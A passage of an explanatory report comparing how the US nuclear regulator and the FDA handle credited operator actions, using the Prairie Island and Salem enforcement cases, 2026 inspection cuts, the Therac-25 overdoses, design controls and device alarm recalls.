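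The penalty was small for a power company. At an assumed price of $25 a megawatt-hour, a 500-megawatt reactor earns $50,000 in four hours. The requirement to obtain an amendment probably mattered more, because the company needed one to keep running the plant. In March 1997 the NRC let the plant continue running on an interim basis until it had an earthquake-resistant water source that would give operators more time. The NRC later accepted the canal for that purpose. It let the company rely on its operators only after checking the conditions they would be working in.

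The second case was Salem Unit 2, where the NRC had approved a semi-automatic switch from tank water to sump water that required more than ten manual steps. In March 1996 the owner changed the emergency procedure, which left operators less time and, in some cases, would have interrupted the flow of water to the core. After a small pipe break, operators would have had 11.3 minutes to complete the switch.

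The owner had tested crews, but not in the case that would leave them the least time, when a valve from the tank fails to close automatically. The simulator couldn't reproduce that failure. The analysis also left out possible operator errors. These omissions were serious because making the switch was one of the most important operator actions at the plant.

The NRC's *EA-97-182 & 97-257* (1997) also classified the Salem violations as Severity Level III. The NRC proposed no penalty because it had already imposed a $600,000 penalty in October 1995 for similar engineering failings, and because the owner had acted quickly once inspectors raised the problem. The new procedure had been in place for about a year by then, although the reactor was shut down.

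Adding manual steps doesn't always need approval. The notice also describes a plant that added steps to its system for taking samples after an accident. The NRC agreed that the change didn't need approval, because the system had no direct role in controlling an accident and operators could get the samples in other ways.

At the time, owners had to ask whether a change "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all. Federal Register (1999) introduced the more lenient "minimal increase" test. Prairie Island's change would probably still need approval, because the NRC's main objection was that it could create a new type of accident, and changes that could do so still require approval.

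### Fewer inspection hours

Detailed engineering inspections, which can catch errors like Salem's, are becoming less frequent. In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that NRC (2026) expects to cut baseline inspection, the routine minimum at every plant, by 38%. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the previous level at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two pressurised water reactors, so the cut would leave about 1,250 hours.

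The main engineering inspection will take 175 hours. NRC staff wanted it every year, but the commissioners chose every three years, which the NRC averages to about 58 hours a year. The NRC will drop its separate procedure for inspecting plant modifications and move the main elements into other inspections. It will also narrow its inspection of operator requalification, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

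The staff based the cuts on 25 years of better performance. The yearly number of events that could have led towards core damage had fallen by about 60%, and reactors were shutting down unexpectedly about half as often as in the early 2000s. This is good evidence that equipment has become more reliable, but much weaker evidence about credited operator actions. An unrealistic response time in a procedure can go unnoticed until an accident requires the action or someone checks the calculation, because it doesn't trip the reactor.

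One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). Resident inspectors will remain at existing plants, but the NRC hasn't decided whether advanced reactors need them. The commissioners ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months, less than one three-year cycle.

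Congress has started asking about the combined effect of these changes. A letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 18 September, cited 27 rulemakings under way and requested the justification for each requirement the NRC had weakened or removed. A week earlier, the NRC had proposed its overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, which would also apply to existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

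### Therac-25

Accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), taught device regulators how dangerous it can be to let operators dismiss fault messages. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

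The machine could deliver a low-current electron beam directly or a far stronger one through a target that turned it into X-rays. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to stop the strong beam when the target was out of place. In the Therac-25, software did most of that work. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the fault developed as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons.
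2. Because she edited so fast, the software missed part of the change and left the machine set up wrongly.
3. The machine fired, paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operating manual didn't explain. The screen also showed that the patient had received much less than the planned dose.
4. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again.

The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed dose. Later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. After a pause, an operator could press "P" to continue, up to five times before the machine required a full restart. Operators did this routinely because the machine often paused for trivial reasons. The screen showed an underdose, so pressing "P" was reasonable.

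AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. A second patient received a fatal overdose there in April. The hospital's physicist and the operator then found the cause themselves by repeating the edit until they could trigger the message at will.

The FDA declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in May 1986 and required its manufacturer, AECL, to submit a plan to correct it. AECL first wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the keyboard key used for editing, and the FDA objected that the letter didn't explain the hazard. The two sides were still revising the plan in January 1987 when a different software error caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington. In February, the FDA finally recommended that hospitals stop routine use of the machine until AECL had fixed it.

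The final plan, in mid-1987, added a hardware shutdown independent of the software and required clearer messages. It also removed the "P" option for dose-related faults, so the operator had to re-enter the whole treatment after one occurred. This made continuing slower than stopping, which is similar to how reactor designers treat protective actions.

Two later reforms addressed weaknesses the case had exposed, although other device failures also prompted them. A 1990 law required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices. Previously, only manufacturers and importers had to. In 1996 the FDA added design controls to its quality regulation, so it could inspect how a company had developed and tested a device, including its software.

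### From design file to warning letter

Design controls require a manufacturer to keep evidence that a device does what its designers intended. Since 2 February 2026 the FDA has set these requirements by adopting ISO 13485, the international quality standard, which it considers substantially similar to its old rule. FDA inspectors have gained some access to companies' internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule generally shielded from them.

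Suppose the blood pressure pump from the earlier invented example must switch to its preset rate and sound an alarm 20 seconds after losing its sensor. The manufacturer would have to:

1. write this down as a measurable requirement;
2. design the software, alarm and instructions to meet it;
3. disconnect the sensor in a test and time the response;
4. show that nurses can take over when the alarm sounds;
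5. assess and record any later change, such as a longer wait before the alarm.

If the manufacturer lengthened the wait to 60 seconds, it would also have to decide whether it needed new permission. A device with 510(k) clearance generally needs new clearance if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. As with Section 50.59, the company decides this first. In March 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, partly over a change to a sensor material that had made readings less accurate. Accuracy matters for handovers because both people and automatic pumps use such readings to dose insulin.

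In a warning letter, the FDA lists a company's violations and normally asks for a reply within 15 working days, but it doesn't impose a fine. If the company doesn't fix the violations, the FDA can ask a court to seize products or stop production. The FDA can also act against an insulin controller that doesn't meet the special controls for its type.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The limit is 5 working days if the company must act urgently to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries, but they don't have to report malfunctions.

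### What a log can show

The logs that the FDA recommends can show investigators who was in control at each moment. Suppose a patient is harmed after the blood pressure pump loses its sensor, and the log reads:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | Sensor signal lost |
| 02:10:20 | Automatic control ends, preset rate begins, alarm sounds |
| 02:11:05 | Someone silences the alarm |
| 02:19:40 | Someone changes the rate by hand |

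Someone reached the pump within 45 seconds but took more than 8 minutes to change the dose, so the investigators should look at the display, the training and what else the nurse had to do. If nobody had silenced the alarm until 02:19, the injury could be the same but the remedy would be different, and the investigators would instead ask whether anyone could hear the alarm and how many nurses were on duty.

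Manufacturers can also use logs to find a problem before anyone gets hurt. If clinicians take over from a device 10 times per 1,000 hours of use before a software update and 40 times per 1,000 hours after it, the manufacturer has a reason to investigate even if no patient has been harmed. At Tyler, by contrast, investigators had to reconstruct what the operator had typed by repeating the data entry.

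A log may show that a device sent an alarm but not whether the alarm made a sound. In 2025 Dexcom recalled glucose receivers whose speakers could lose contact with the circuit board, so a wearer might hear nothing when their glucose became dangerously high or low. The FDA classified the recall as Class I, the most serious class, and listed 56 injuries and no deaths.

Another speaker fault that year, in some of Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pumps, could trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery and cut the pump's connection to the glucose sensor. The wearer had to notice the error and arrange another source of insulin. Tandem had reported 59 injuries and no deaths when it announced the correction in August. It planned a software update that would detect speaker faults earlier and add persistent vibration alarms, which would give wearers more warning but wouldn't repair the wiring.

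### What does each system tend to miss?

The NRC watches a small number of plants closely, while the FDA oversees a huge number of devices from a distance:

| Stage | Reactors | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence for each plant | Clearance or approval for each product, if required |
| Users | Licensed operators, tested regularly | Clinicians or patients, usually with no FDA test |
| Changes | Owner applies Section 50.59 | Manufacturer decides whether to apply again |
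| Routine checks | Resident and visiting inspectors | Occasional inspections of the manufacturer |
| After a failure | Violations, penalties and orders | Reports, recalls, warning letters and court action |

Continuous inspection can miss an untested assumption. Prairie Island began operating in the early 1970s, and its original tests never confirmed that the emergency intake line would supply enough water at low river levels. The shortfall went undiscovered for more than 20 years, until the company's own review led to a test. Because the country has fewer than 100 power reactors and very few serious accidents, the NRC has to look for errors of this kind rather than wait for experience to expose them.

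The FDA has far more experience, but much of it comes from injuries to patients. Suppose a fault injures one user in 50,000 each year. A year-long study of 1,000 people would have only a 2% chance of including a case. Among 500,000 users, the same fault would injure about 10 people a year, enough to reveal a pattern if someone connected the injuries to the device.

Often nobody notices that a medical device has failed. A device wearer found unconscious with low glucose may seem to have had an ordinary complication of diabetes. Failures are even easier to miss when someone prevents the harm. If a pump fails to sound its alarm but a passing nurse notices in time, the hospital has no duty to report the malfunction. The manufacturer must report it only if it learns of the failure and judges that a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm.
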